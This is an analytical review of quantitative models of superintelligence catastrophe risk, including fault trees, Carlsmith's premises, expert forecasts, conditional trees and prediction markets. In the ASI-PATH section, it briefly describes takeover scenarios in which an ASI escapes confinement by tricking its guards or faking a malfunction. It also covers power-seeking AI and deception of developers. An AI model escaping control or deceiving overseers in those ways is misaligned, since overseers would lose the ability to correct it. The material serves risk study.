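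The chance that alignment is inadequate without a race hardly affects the risk estimate, so experts should spend their time on the other questions. But changing one probability at a time understates the total uncertainty. If all six probabilities were 10%, the risk would be 0.1%, and if all six were 90%, it would be about 73%.

The zeros in the tables need checking too. The network gives catastrophe a probability of zero if alignment is inadequate but oversight works. If that probability were 10%, the overall risk would rise from 8% to 10.4%. A modeller who treats an event as impossible may not think to include it in a sensitivity analysis.

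Small errors in the probability of each step also compound along a chain of causes. If five steps each have a 50% chance of following from the last, the chance that all five happen is about 3.1%. If the modeller puts each step at 65% instead, it is about 11.6%. Nobody could confidently distinguish 50% from 65% for most questions about ASI, yet that difference at every step nearly quadruples the result.

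A calculated answer can mislead by looking more reliable than the guesses it came from. An answer of 8.03% from a model with 40 nodes might look like a measurement, while a forecaster's estimate of "about 8%" is obviously an opinion. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers that seem precise, and that the diagram itself is a strong assumption that is difficult to check.

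Even so, a network can be useful when its numbers are poor. Pearl notes that the independence assumptions in the diagram don't depend on the exact probabilities, so people can debate whether a race affects oversight before they agree on how much. They can also use the network to find where they disagree. Two forecasters who estimate the risk at 13.6% and 2.4% might discover that their tables match except for the chance of a race, which they put at 90% and 10%. They could then look for evidence about whether companies are racing instead of arguing about catastrophe in general.

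## What causal models of superintelligence catastrophe exist, and what do they show?

Causal models of AI catastrophe range from a fault tree without probabilities to a Bayesian network that gives the risk to two decimal places. The most widely discussed model is a chain of six premises, and its reviewers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A model that allows such different estimates can't give a reliable measure of the risk. But the models do help people identify which steps they disagree about and which steps a government or company could try to block.

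### A fault tree from seed AI to catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, called ASI-PATH, for one kind of catastrophe. In this scenario, people first build a seed AI, an AI that can improve its own hardware or software. In a process called takeoff, the seed AI produces a more intelligent successor, which produces another, until the result is an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The ASI then gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

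The catastrophe happens only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. Takeoff can produce an ASI.
2. Someone builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting on its unsafe goals.

The model joins the conditions with "and" gates, so blocking any one prevents the catastrophe. Experts dispute several of them. Some think a sufficiently intelligent AI would become cooperative on its own, so condition 5 would not hold. Others reply that almost any simple goal could be dangerous. For example, an AI that only wanted to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage, which would make condition 6 certain.

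The tree doesn't count humanity's loss of control as a catastrophe in itself, so an ASI that took over the world and ruled it well would not qualify. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that this is contestable. For someone who considers permanent loss of control catastrophic, the first three conditions would be enough.

Each condition has its own causes. Developers could design a seed AI from scratch or emulate a human brain by scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model. Containment fails only if limits on takeoff and restrictions on the finished ASI both fail. People would have time to intervene in a "soft" takeoff but not in a "hard" one, which happens too quickly.

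Barrett and Baum marked five places where people could intervene:

| Intervention | What it could prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards for risky research | Someone building a seed AI, or an ASI without containment | Boards may misjudge projects or never hear about secret ones |
| More safety research | Unsafe goals | Funders may not know which projects reduce the risk |
| Enhancing human abilities | AI outpacing people in a soft takeoff | A hard takeoff would still be too fast, and the technology may come too late |
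| Confinement, such as letting an AI only answer questions | An ASI escaping | The ASI could trick its guards or fake a malfunction |
| Enforcement by other AI systems | An ASI escaping | The other systems must be willing and able to stop it |

Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They were also unsure how some safety measures combine, so they labelled two gates "AND/OR?". If either safe design before takeoff or good training during takeoff is enough to make the AI's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when both measures fail. If the AI needs both, one failure is enough. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 25% in the first case and 75% in the second. The other uncertain gate joins four measures, and the same assumption gives about 6% or 94%. Better estimates for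 each measure would be of little use until researchers know how the measures combine.

### Where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree

In 2017, Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used ASI-PATH to study a disagreement between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is much more optimistic about ASI. They traced it to three questions: whether people can tell what values an AI holds, whether they can create an AI with values they approve of, and whether an AI could develop such values by itself. The last two match conditions 4 and 5. Using illustrative numbers, they found that the estimated risk could change greatly depending on which expert's views they used.

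The original model included part of this dispute. Some researchers want developers to prove mathematically, before launch, that a seed AI's goals will stay safe. Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt would instead guide the AI as it grows, using rewards and punishments somewhat as a parent does. Their approach needs a soft takeoff, because a hard one would leave no time for teaching. People who seem to disagree about safety methods may therefore disagree about how fast takeoff will be.

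An invented example shows how a tree can help people decide which disagreement to discuss first. Two analysts give a 20% chance that an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, and agree that nothing would deter it. The first gives an 80% chance that people fail to make its goals safe and a 90% chance that it doesn't then fix them itself. The second gives 40% and 30%. Their risk estimates are therefore 14.4% and 2.4%. If the second analyst adopted the first's 80%, her estimate would rise to 4.8%. If she instead adopted the first's 90%, it would rise to 7.2%, so they should first discuss whether the AI would fix its own goals.

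### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a simpler model in 2021, while he worked at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument* lists these properties as agentic planning, strategic awareness and advanced capabilities. Such a system might fall short of ASI and doesn't have to come from a seed AI.

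Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, later asked some of them to estimate the same premises. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises*, compares their median answers from May 2023 with his own:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
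| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
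| All six | 5% | 1% |

Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith multiplied his six numbers to get about 5%. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, even though their overall answer was 1%. Their medians for those three multiply to about 42%, twice his 21%. If the first three premises are true, Carlsmith's other estimates imply a 25% chance of catastrophe, while the superforecasters' imply about 0.5%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters mainly disagree about whether people can limit the damage once AI systems start seeking power, not about whether such systems will exist.

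The last premise is partly a question of ethics. Someone who thinks a future run by AI could still be good might give the premise a low probability while expecting the same events as someone who gives it a high one. Carlsmith gives this as an extra reason not to defer to the superforecasters on this premise.

Multiplying all six of the superforecasters' medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the premises together. This gap can arise without any of them making a mistake, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. Some of their answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half the probability they gave to Carlsmith's first premise, and he leaves open whether the different definitions justify so large a gap. If AGI arrives by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that it escapes control and causes an existential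 catastrophe by 2200.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments didn't persuade him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions so far in the future. But he accepted that their answers should count for something, because if their agreement would have made him more confident, then by Bayes' rule their disagreement should make him less confident.

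### What the reviewers thought

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report, including philosophers and AI researchers, also gave estimates. The median of their overall answers was just under 3%. Seven of them show how much the details varied:

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
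| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both gave 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone could build such systems by 2070, while the anonymous reviewer thought this was almost certainly possible but expected people to catch problems before they did serious damage. If developers built these systems tomorrow, Wallace's estimate should rise to about 20%, while the anonymous reviewer's would barely change. Their overall probabilities alone would not reveal this disagreement.

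Several reviewers focused on warning shots, which are failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. The anonymous reviewer was optimistic that they would lead developers to fix problems early. Kokotajlo thought there were many ways a suitable warning could fail to occur. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and gave the 77% estimate, thought few AI systems would be powerful enough to cause a major disaster yet weak enough for people to stop, and society would respond badly anyway. Nanda suggested adding a separate variable for warning shots.

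### MTAIR's map of the whole debate

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to include many more such variables in a model. The model grew out of a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main "cruxes", meaning disagreements that affect people's overall conclusions. The project's members expanded the diagram by reviewing the literature and consulting experts.

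They divided the model into modules. One covers analogies and past cases that might help us understand advanced intelligence. Others cover the routes to building it, the speed of takeoff, the risk that training gives a system unintended goals, the prospects of different kinds of safety research, and how all this could lead to disaster. An answer in one module affects the others. For example, someone who expects a sudden takeoff should also expect fewer warning shots and have less faith in safety methods that depend on trial and error.

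The project also built a demonstration around Carlsmith's premises. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the demonstration combined his chain of premises with "outside views", such as forecasts of when AGI will arrive and the effects of past transformative technologies, and let users weight these against the chain. This helps people who distrust long arguments, but they still have to choose the weights.

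MTAIR's software can accept probabilities, but the project's main product was the map. Its members found that experts' estimates about AI differed far more than estimates in most fields do. Two weather forecasters rarely give a 15% and an 80% chance of rain for the same day, but a gap that large is ordinary among AI experts. The members therefore wanted to record disagreement among experts separately from each expert's own uncertainty, which requires more estimates from more people.

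Labour was another obstacle. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that formalising a single argument took 200 to 400 hours of expert time, although it inferred this from team reports and the models' complexity. It also reports that the models went out of date quickly and needed specialist software that many of the experts couldn't use.

### Pilditch's Bayesian network

Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences, built a fully quantified network in 2022, taking most of his assumptions from published estimates and analyses. It gives these probabilities of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI:

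| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.68% (± 1.25) | 6.53% (± 4.32) |
| If someone builds AGI by 2070 | 5.32% (± 3.42) | 11.22% (± 6.86) |

The 2070 figures imply about a 32% chance that someone builds AGI by then, half the probability Carlsmith gave his first premise. This difference explains most of the gap between Pilditch's 1.68% and Carlsmith's 5%. Pilditch's estimate rises to 5.3% if AGI is built by 2070, and Carlsmith's rises to 7.9% if his first premise holds. Those estimates are close for this subject, although the two men define the technology differently.

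Pilditch mainly argues that a chain of conditional probabilities hides causes. In his teaching example, there is a 30% chance that building AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if so, which makes the overall chance that AGI is built 24%. He then adds a second cause, a 60% chance that people have an incentive to build it. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is now 90% with the incentive and 5% without, so the overall chance falls to about 17%.

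He treats the difference as an error in the simpler calculation, but the total fell because the new numbers imply a 56% chance that someone builds AGI if it is feasible, down from 80%. Adding a cause can help a forecaster notice that her first estimate was too high, but it doesn't by itself lower the estimated risk.

Shared causes are a better reason to use a network. Pilditch points out that a strong incentive could make people more likely both to build AGI and to deploy it. His ranges reflect uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that his diagram is wrong.

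### Using language models to build the networks

Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a program that is meant to reduce the labour. AMTAIR gives a written argument to a language model, which identifies the variables and the causal links between them. A person can check the diagram of these links before the probabilities are added. AMTAIR then generates a question for each probability the network needs, and the language model answers from the text if it can and otherwise makes an estimate.

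*AMTAIR*, the chapter on the program's design, applies the program to Carlsmith's report. The program generated more than 100 questions, but Carlsmith had estimated only six premises, so the language model supplied many of the answers. For example, it put the chance that developers deploy a potentially misaligned system at 90% if they have strong incentives and the AI deceives them, and at 30% if neither is true. A reader could easily mistake these estimates for Carlsmith's.

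The chapter's sample output is also inconsistent. It gives a 20.8% chance that humanity loses power, a 95% chance of catastrophe if that happens, and no chance otherwise. These figures imply a 19.8% risk of catastrophe, but the output lists 5%. The 20.8% is the product of the probabilities Carlsmith gives his first three premises, whereas his estimate for disempowerment is the product of the first five, about 5.4%. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, another chapter of the thesis, lists different estimates for Carlsmith's premises. They multiply to 6.4%, but the chapter also gives the total as 5%.

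As a check, Meyer had Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer map another paper by hand. They agreed almost completely on the structure, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. One reason was vague language, such as the paper's statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare". According to the chapter, reasonable readers could take this to mean anything from 40% to 70%. Meyer chose this paper partly because it discusses several causal pathways explicitly, according to an appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*. Other texts may therefore be harder to map.

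The exercise measured how well two people agreed, but the chapter reports no score for how closely the program matched them and says that comprehensive testing is still to come. The program took less than two minutes, compared with four to six hours for each person, but anyone relying on the network still has to check its numbers.

AMTAIR can also estimate a policy's effects. In one example, a safety certificate cuts the chance that developers deploy a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. Most of this result comes from assuming that certification is 80–90% effective. The model can show that deployment is a useful place to intervene, but it provides no evidence that the certificates would work.

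*Discussion*, a later chapter, responds to the complaint that exact probabilities give false confidence. It argues that each probability holds only under the stated assumptions, and that people often need to know only whether a number is closer to 10% or 90%. This is a fair defence of using rough numbers to compare policies, but a weaker one of reporting the final risk, because overall risks of 1% and 10% could justify very different policies.

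### Does multiplying premises make the risk look too small?

Critics of Carlsmith's method worry about the "multi-stage fallacy", the tendency to underestimate an event's probability by splitting it into many steps. People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the chance of all six is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 80% gets 26%.

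Kokotajlo's answers may be an example. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall probability of 65%. He could also have been including catastrophes that don't require every premise. Soares used only three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%.

Soares also argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Whether a forecaster lists the requirements for catastrophe or for survival can greatly change her estimate. Suppose she cautiously gives each of five requirements an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones are met. The risk of catastrophe is 33% if all five are needed for catastrophe, and 67% if all five are needed for survival.

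Multiplying is still correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Caution can also make the product too high, because someone who never gives a step less than 10% will overstate the chance of an unlikely chain. Forecasters can check the product by estimating the overall probability directly and comparing the two. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their two figures differed and in which direction. If a forecaster's two figures differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

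Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, requires estimating how likely humanity is to be disempowered if AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage while seeking power. That damage would be evidence that developers can't control their systems, which makes disempowerment more likely, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which makes it less likely. Someone who pictures the present world instead could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

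### Routes the chain leaves out

Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers only catastrophes in which misaligned AI seeks power, and only until 2070. It excludes, for example, a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI's help, so it is not an estimate of the total risk from AI. One reviewer, Levinstein, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would hand power to AI voluntarily. Another thought the framing neglected links between misuse and misalignment, which could make both more likely.

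ASI-PATH has "or" gates for different routes and catch-all branches, such as "other seed AI", for anything its authors missed. These branches make the model's gaps explicit, but it is hard to assign them probabilities. Leaving them at zero underestimates the risk, while a figure such as 5% is a guess about something nobody has described.

### Averaging over uncertain premises

"Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay by Froolow on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied Monte Carlo simulation to Carlsmith's chain, using a range of estimates for each premise. Most of the results were low, because one small probability makes the whole product small. Froolow concluded that we are more likely to live in a low-risk world than a single overall estimate would suggest.

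One objection to Froolow's approach is that the overall probability of catastrophe is the average across possible worlds, not the probability in a typical one. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety needs the average, because she might be in one of the few high-risk worlds. The approach is still useful for deciding what to research, since learning which world we are in would be very valuable.

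Another objection is that drawing each premise's probability separately treats the premises as unrelated. Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each person's six numbers and averaging the nine results gives 11.2%. A simulation that took each premise from a different, randomly chosen reviewer would average 5.6%. The average would be lower because the simulation would often combine a pessimist's view of one premise with an optimist's view of another, whereas the real pessimists were pessimistic about several premises at once.

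The choice of pooling rule matters even more. The nine results have a mean of 11.2%, a median of 3.5% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.3%. Kokotajlo's estimate alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the mean, while Thorstad's tiny estimate pulls down the geometric mean.

### Recent work on AI risk models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk still describes scenarios without giving probabilities. The quantified models it discusses in most detail concern people using AI for cyberattacks, for which there is at least some data on past incidents.

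A newer framework by Wisakanto and colleagues adapts the risk assessments used for nuclear power. Assessors trace possible paths forward from an AI system's capabilities and backward from societal harm. They then place the risk in a band instead of giving an exact probability, and record their assumptions. A band is easier to defend than a figure like 1.68%, although choosing one still requires judgement.

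Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which kinds of risk call for a fault tree, a Bayesian network or some other structure. Two groups that model the same scenario differently may not be able to compare their answers. Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Checking this gets harder as models grow, because any pair of inputs might be correlated. Five inputs have 10 pairs, while 100 inputs, roughly the number of questions AMTAIR generated for Carlsmith's report, have 4,950.

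No one has validated the overall probability from any of these models, but events could test some of the steps, such as whether developers build the systems Carlsmith describes and whether those systems cause $1 trillion of damage. His last two premises account for most of the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters', but if humanity did permanently lose power to AI, the evidence would come too late to be useful.

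## How can forecasts about the next few years inform a forecast for 2100?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to use the result. But some events that would make extinction more or less likely could happen by 2030. Researchers therefore look for indicator questions, which are questions that resolve soon and should change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk once answered.

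### How much can one answer change?

Let U be the distant outcome, such as extinction caused by AI, and C an indicator. A forecaster's probabilities have to satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Her estimate today must therefore equal the average of the two estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose she gives U a 1% chance and C a 10% chance, and would raise her estimate of U to 4% if C happened. She must then lower it to about 0.67% if C doesn't happen.

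If C happened, her estimate could rise to 10% at most. At that limit, the 10% chance of C times the 10% risk given C would account for her entire 1% estimate, so she would have to consider extinction impossible without C.

The same limit applies to everything she might learn. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance can't also think there is more than a 1-in-500 chance that evidence will one day raise her estimate to 50%. If she did, her estimate today would be too low. Sceptics should therefore expect most indicators to change their estimates only a little, and they should think it very unlikely that any event that would change their minds will happen.

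### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find good indicators by interviewing people about what would change their minds. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each event multiplies the risk by some factor. Interviewees needed only about ten minutes to learn how one works.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would greatly raise this estimate. They usually repeated the question for two later dates, so that each tree contained a series of increasingly serious warnings. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable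 questions.

The experts came from recommendations by the project's funders and the researchers' own contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk above 10%. The researchers added the superforecasters partly to include people who were less worried.

The interviewers and other question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One expert had described AI locking many people out of control over their own lives, followed by an inadequate response. The resulting question on "administrative disempowerment" resolves "yes" if any of five things happens by 2030, such as AI systems preventing 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for a year. The question is much easier to judge than the original idea, but it omits the inadequate response. It might also count a government that uses AI to enforce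 its own blacklist, which isn't obviously a step towards extinction.

Eight superforecasters, who all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, then rated the questions. They spent about a minute on each question in a first round and were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. Eleven experts who were more worried each rated a few questions.

### The value of information

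A good indicator has to be reasonably likely to happen and to make a large difference if it does. McCaslin and colleagues combine these requirements in a measure called the value of information:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI is the amount by which the forecaster expects the answer to improve her logarithmic score on U. Its maximum is the value of learning U itself:

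maximum VOI = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

Dividing VOI by this maximum gives the share of her uncertainty about U that she expects the answer to remove.

One superforecaster in the study gave extinction a 0.1% chance and administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but would raise the risk of extinction to 10% if it happened. By the first formula in this section, the risk would fall to about 0.05% if it didn't. The two values of D are about 0.367 and 0.00015, so

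VOI = 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020

The maximum for someone at 0.1% is about 0.0079, so the question would remove 25% of this person's uncertainty. Although the event has only a 0.5% chance, the question would remove this much because half of this person's total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) came from futures in which AI systems had already restricted people's lives in this way by 2030.

### Which indicators scored best?

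The table shows the five questions that superforecasters rated highest and the one that experts rated highest. "Change in risk" is the average factor by which superforecasters would multiply their estimate of extinction risk if the event happened.

| Indicator | Deadline | Chance, superforecasters | Change in risk | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
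| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | × 23 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 16% | × 13 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | × 2.5 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 38% | × 2.4 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 39% | × 1.9 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
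| Nobody has built an aligned AGI | 2070 | 34% | × 0.8 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The last row shows that if there were still no aligned AGI in 2070, the experts would become more worried but the superforecasters would become slightly less worried, perhaps because the superforecasters would take it as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind.

Some of the averages are inconsistent with each other. An event with a 16% chance can't raise a forecaster's risk estimate by a factor of more than about six, yet the average factor for administrative disempowerment is 13. The average is that high because the superforecaster in the worked example would multiply the risk by 100, while the other seven would, on average, leave theirs unchanged. Without that one person, the question's score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The top question in the table also ranks first because of a single strong opinion.

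McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by about 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = .10). Two of the popular questions, on whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster and whether AI would generate a full-length film, scored 0.00%.

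The comparison gives the interview questions an advantage. Most of them had already done well in the round of quick ratings by the same superforecasters and by colleagues standing in for the experts, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. People on platforms forecast the questions that interest them, whether or not those questions bear on extinction. Even the interview questions for 2030 would remove only about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average.

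Only seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts answered each question, and no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. The study therefore does less to show that any particular indicator deserves special attention than to show that asking people what would change their minds produces more useful questions.

The method also takes a lot of work, which language models might reduce. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum post, describes a session at a 2023 forecasting event where half the participants wrote indicator questions for topics such as the share of married couples who will be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated these alongside questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the model's questions as more informative, but the post stresses that the test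 was small.

### Will forecasters update as they expect to?

Value-of-information scores depend on people predicting their own reactions, so they show only how much people think they would learn. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking these predictions by surveying participants again as questions resolve, beginning in 2030, and comparing their new estimates with those their trees implied.

There are reasons to doubt that the superforecasters know which questions are informative. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between their quick ratings and the more careful ones they gave two months later was only 0.03. Every superforecaster rated the question about deep-learning revenue as worthless in the first round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the next round. The person who gave administrative disempowerment 25% had previously given it 1.8%. Ratings of the later questions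 were much more stable overall, with a correlation of 0.99, but on four of the six questions the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.4.

Two superforecasters also raised their overall estimates about fourfold between July 2023 and early 2024, years before the deadline of any leading indicator. One went from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events during those months or the exercise of thinking through scenarios could have caused the increases. If the exercise caused them, thinking through scenarios can change someone's estimate more than many of the indicators would.

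Participants in that exercise estimated the risk under every combination of four leading indicators. If all four happened, the superforecasters' average estimate would rise 10.7-fold, from 0.94% to about 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. Multiplying the four separate factors in the table would instead raise the estimate about 1,400-fold, to far above 100%. Anyone who uses several indicators together therefore has to ask about the combinations.

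It may also be hard to tell whether an indicator has happened. The power-seeking question counts an incident only if developers try to "disable or destroy" an AI system that cost at least $5 million after it does something on a list that includes hacking and manipulating people. If a system hacked into another company and its developer paused it for two weeks, forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether that counted. They might also change their estimates of the probability of extinction after such an incident, whatever the official answer.

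### Conditional questions on platforms

Platforms can collect conditional forecasts from many more people than an interviewer can. In a conditional pair on Metaculus, users forecast a "child" question twice, once assuming the answer to a "parent" question is yes and once assuming it is no (*Introducing Conditional Pairs*, 2023). When the parent resolves, the platform cancels the forecasts that assumed the wrong answer. Metaculus has since allowed child questions whose answer is a number or a date, such as when people will reach Mars if SpaceX does or doesn't reach orbit.

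A market can do the same with ordinary contracts. If a contract on C costs 20 cents and a contract that pays only if both C and U happen costs 2 cents, the implied probability of U given C is 10%. Traders can also bet on U directly and get their money back if C doesn't happen, but then they have little reason to research an unlikely condition. If C has a 6% chance, they would get a refund 94% of the time.

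The Metaculus series *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the extinction question from the conditional trees study, four of the study's indicators, and four conditional pairs linking the indicators to extinction. The indicators will resolve by 2030 or 2050, but the half of each pair whose condition is met stays open until 2100. Forecasters can therefore get a timely score for predicting an indicator, but not for judging how it changes the probability of extinction.

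### Why a conditional price need not show an effect

A conditional forecast can link C to U even if making C happen would not affect U, because both could have the same cause.

For example, governments might be more likely to sign an AI safety treaty if AI turned out to be dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it does, and that governments would sign with a probability of 80% if so and 10% if not. Suppose also that the treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if it isn't.

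| | With a treaty | Without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What a conditional market would show | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| The risk if someone could impose the choice | 2.4% | 4.8% |

A perfectly accurate market would make the treaty look as if it more than tripled the risk. If governments sign, it is probably because AI has turned out to be dangerous, and the market price reflects that. A politician who used the market to decide how to vote would therefore reject a treaty that reduces the risk.

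More traders or more money wouldn't solve this. A market could estimate a treaty's effect if governments decided by lottery whether to adopt it, but no government would do that. The alternative is to ask directly about the effect of intervening. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a commercial AI forecasting tool, tells users to choose one function for conditions they only observe and another for decisions they control. The second function has to assume what an intervention would change, so it still needs a causal model.

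An indicator can still be useful if it and the outcome only share a cause. If governments sign a treaty only when they are frightened, the signing is a useful warning even if the treaty makes everyone safer. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require their indicators to cause the outcome, so their list can help people decide how worried to be but not which events a government should try to prevent.

### Markets that link their questions

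On an ordinary platform, someone has to notice when a change in one question's price should affect another's. A combinatorial prediction market updates related prices automatically. Suppose C is priced at 20%, and U at 10% if C happens and 1% if it doesn't. The overall price of U is then 2.8%. If a trader who knows nothing about extinction raises C to 50%, the price of U rises to 5.5%. Another trader could change the link between C and U by betting that U is more likely than 10% if C happens.

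A set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has about 10³⁰¹ combinations of answers, far too many to price separately, so the software uses a Bayesian network. When someone trades, the software changes one entry in the network's tables and recalculates the prices. It can do this exactly and quickly if the network is close to a tree, with few loops among its links.

Hanson's group at George Mason University built two such markets with funding from IARPA, which pays for research for the US intelligence agencies. The first, DAGGRE, ran from September 2011 to May 2013 and covered foreign events. It had few users for its 100 or so open questions, and those users had little reason to be accurate. According to Hanson and colleagues, it paid users a total of $3,000 a month, but none of the pay depended on performance. DAGGRE added the combinatorial system, which Hanson had waited nine years to demonstrate,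 only partway through its run.

SciCast replaced it and covered science and technology. Hanson wrote in a blog post, *Announcing: SciCast*, that the team had rewritten the software to support ten times as many users and questions, and had formed partnerships with two large scientific and engineering societies. The team planned for about 1,000 questions and 3,000 users a month, with no pay. But SciCast lost its main IARPA funding. It expected a new sponsor to let it reopen in the autumn of 2015, according to the Wikipedia article *SciCast*, but it was still on hiatus in January 2016.

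SciCast's loss of funding isn't evidence that its forecasts were bad. There is also little reason to assume that adding a network improves forecasts. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) compared several methods on data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. An average of people's forecasts, corrected for calibration, was the most accurate and beat two kinds of Bayesian network. Martin's networks used facts about each forecast, such as how far it was from the average, and didn't link different events, so the result doesn't directly test markets like SciCast.

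### What a market on AI risk would need

A combinatorial market on AI risk could link near-term questions about revenue, accidents and regulation to a question about extinction, so that news about any of them would immediately change the long-term forecast. The direct cost could be modest, since a sponsor using the logarithmic rule with b = 100 would lose at most about $69,000 on 1,000 yes-or-no questions that all started at 50%. Attracting enough informed traders would be harder, and the sponsor would have to keep the market open until at least 2030 for most of the early indicators to resolve.

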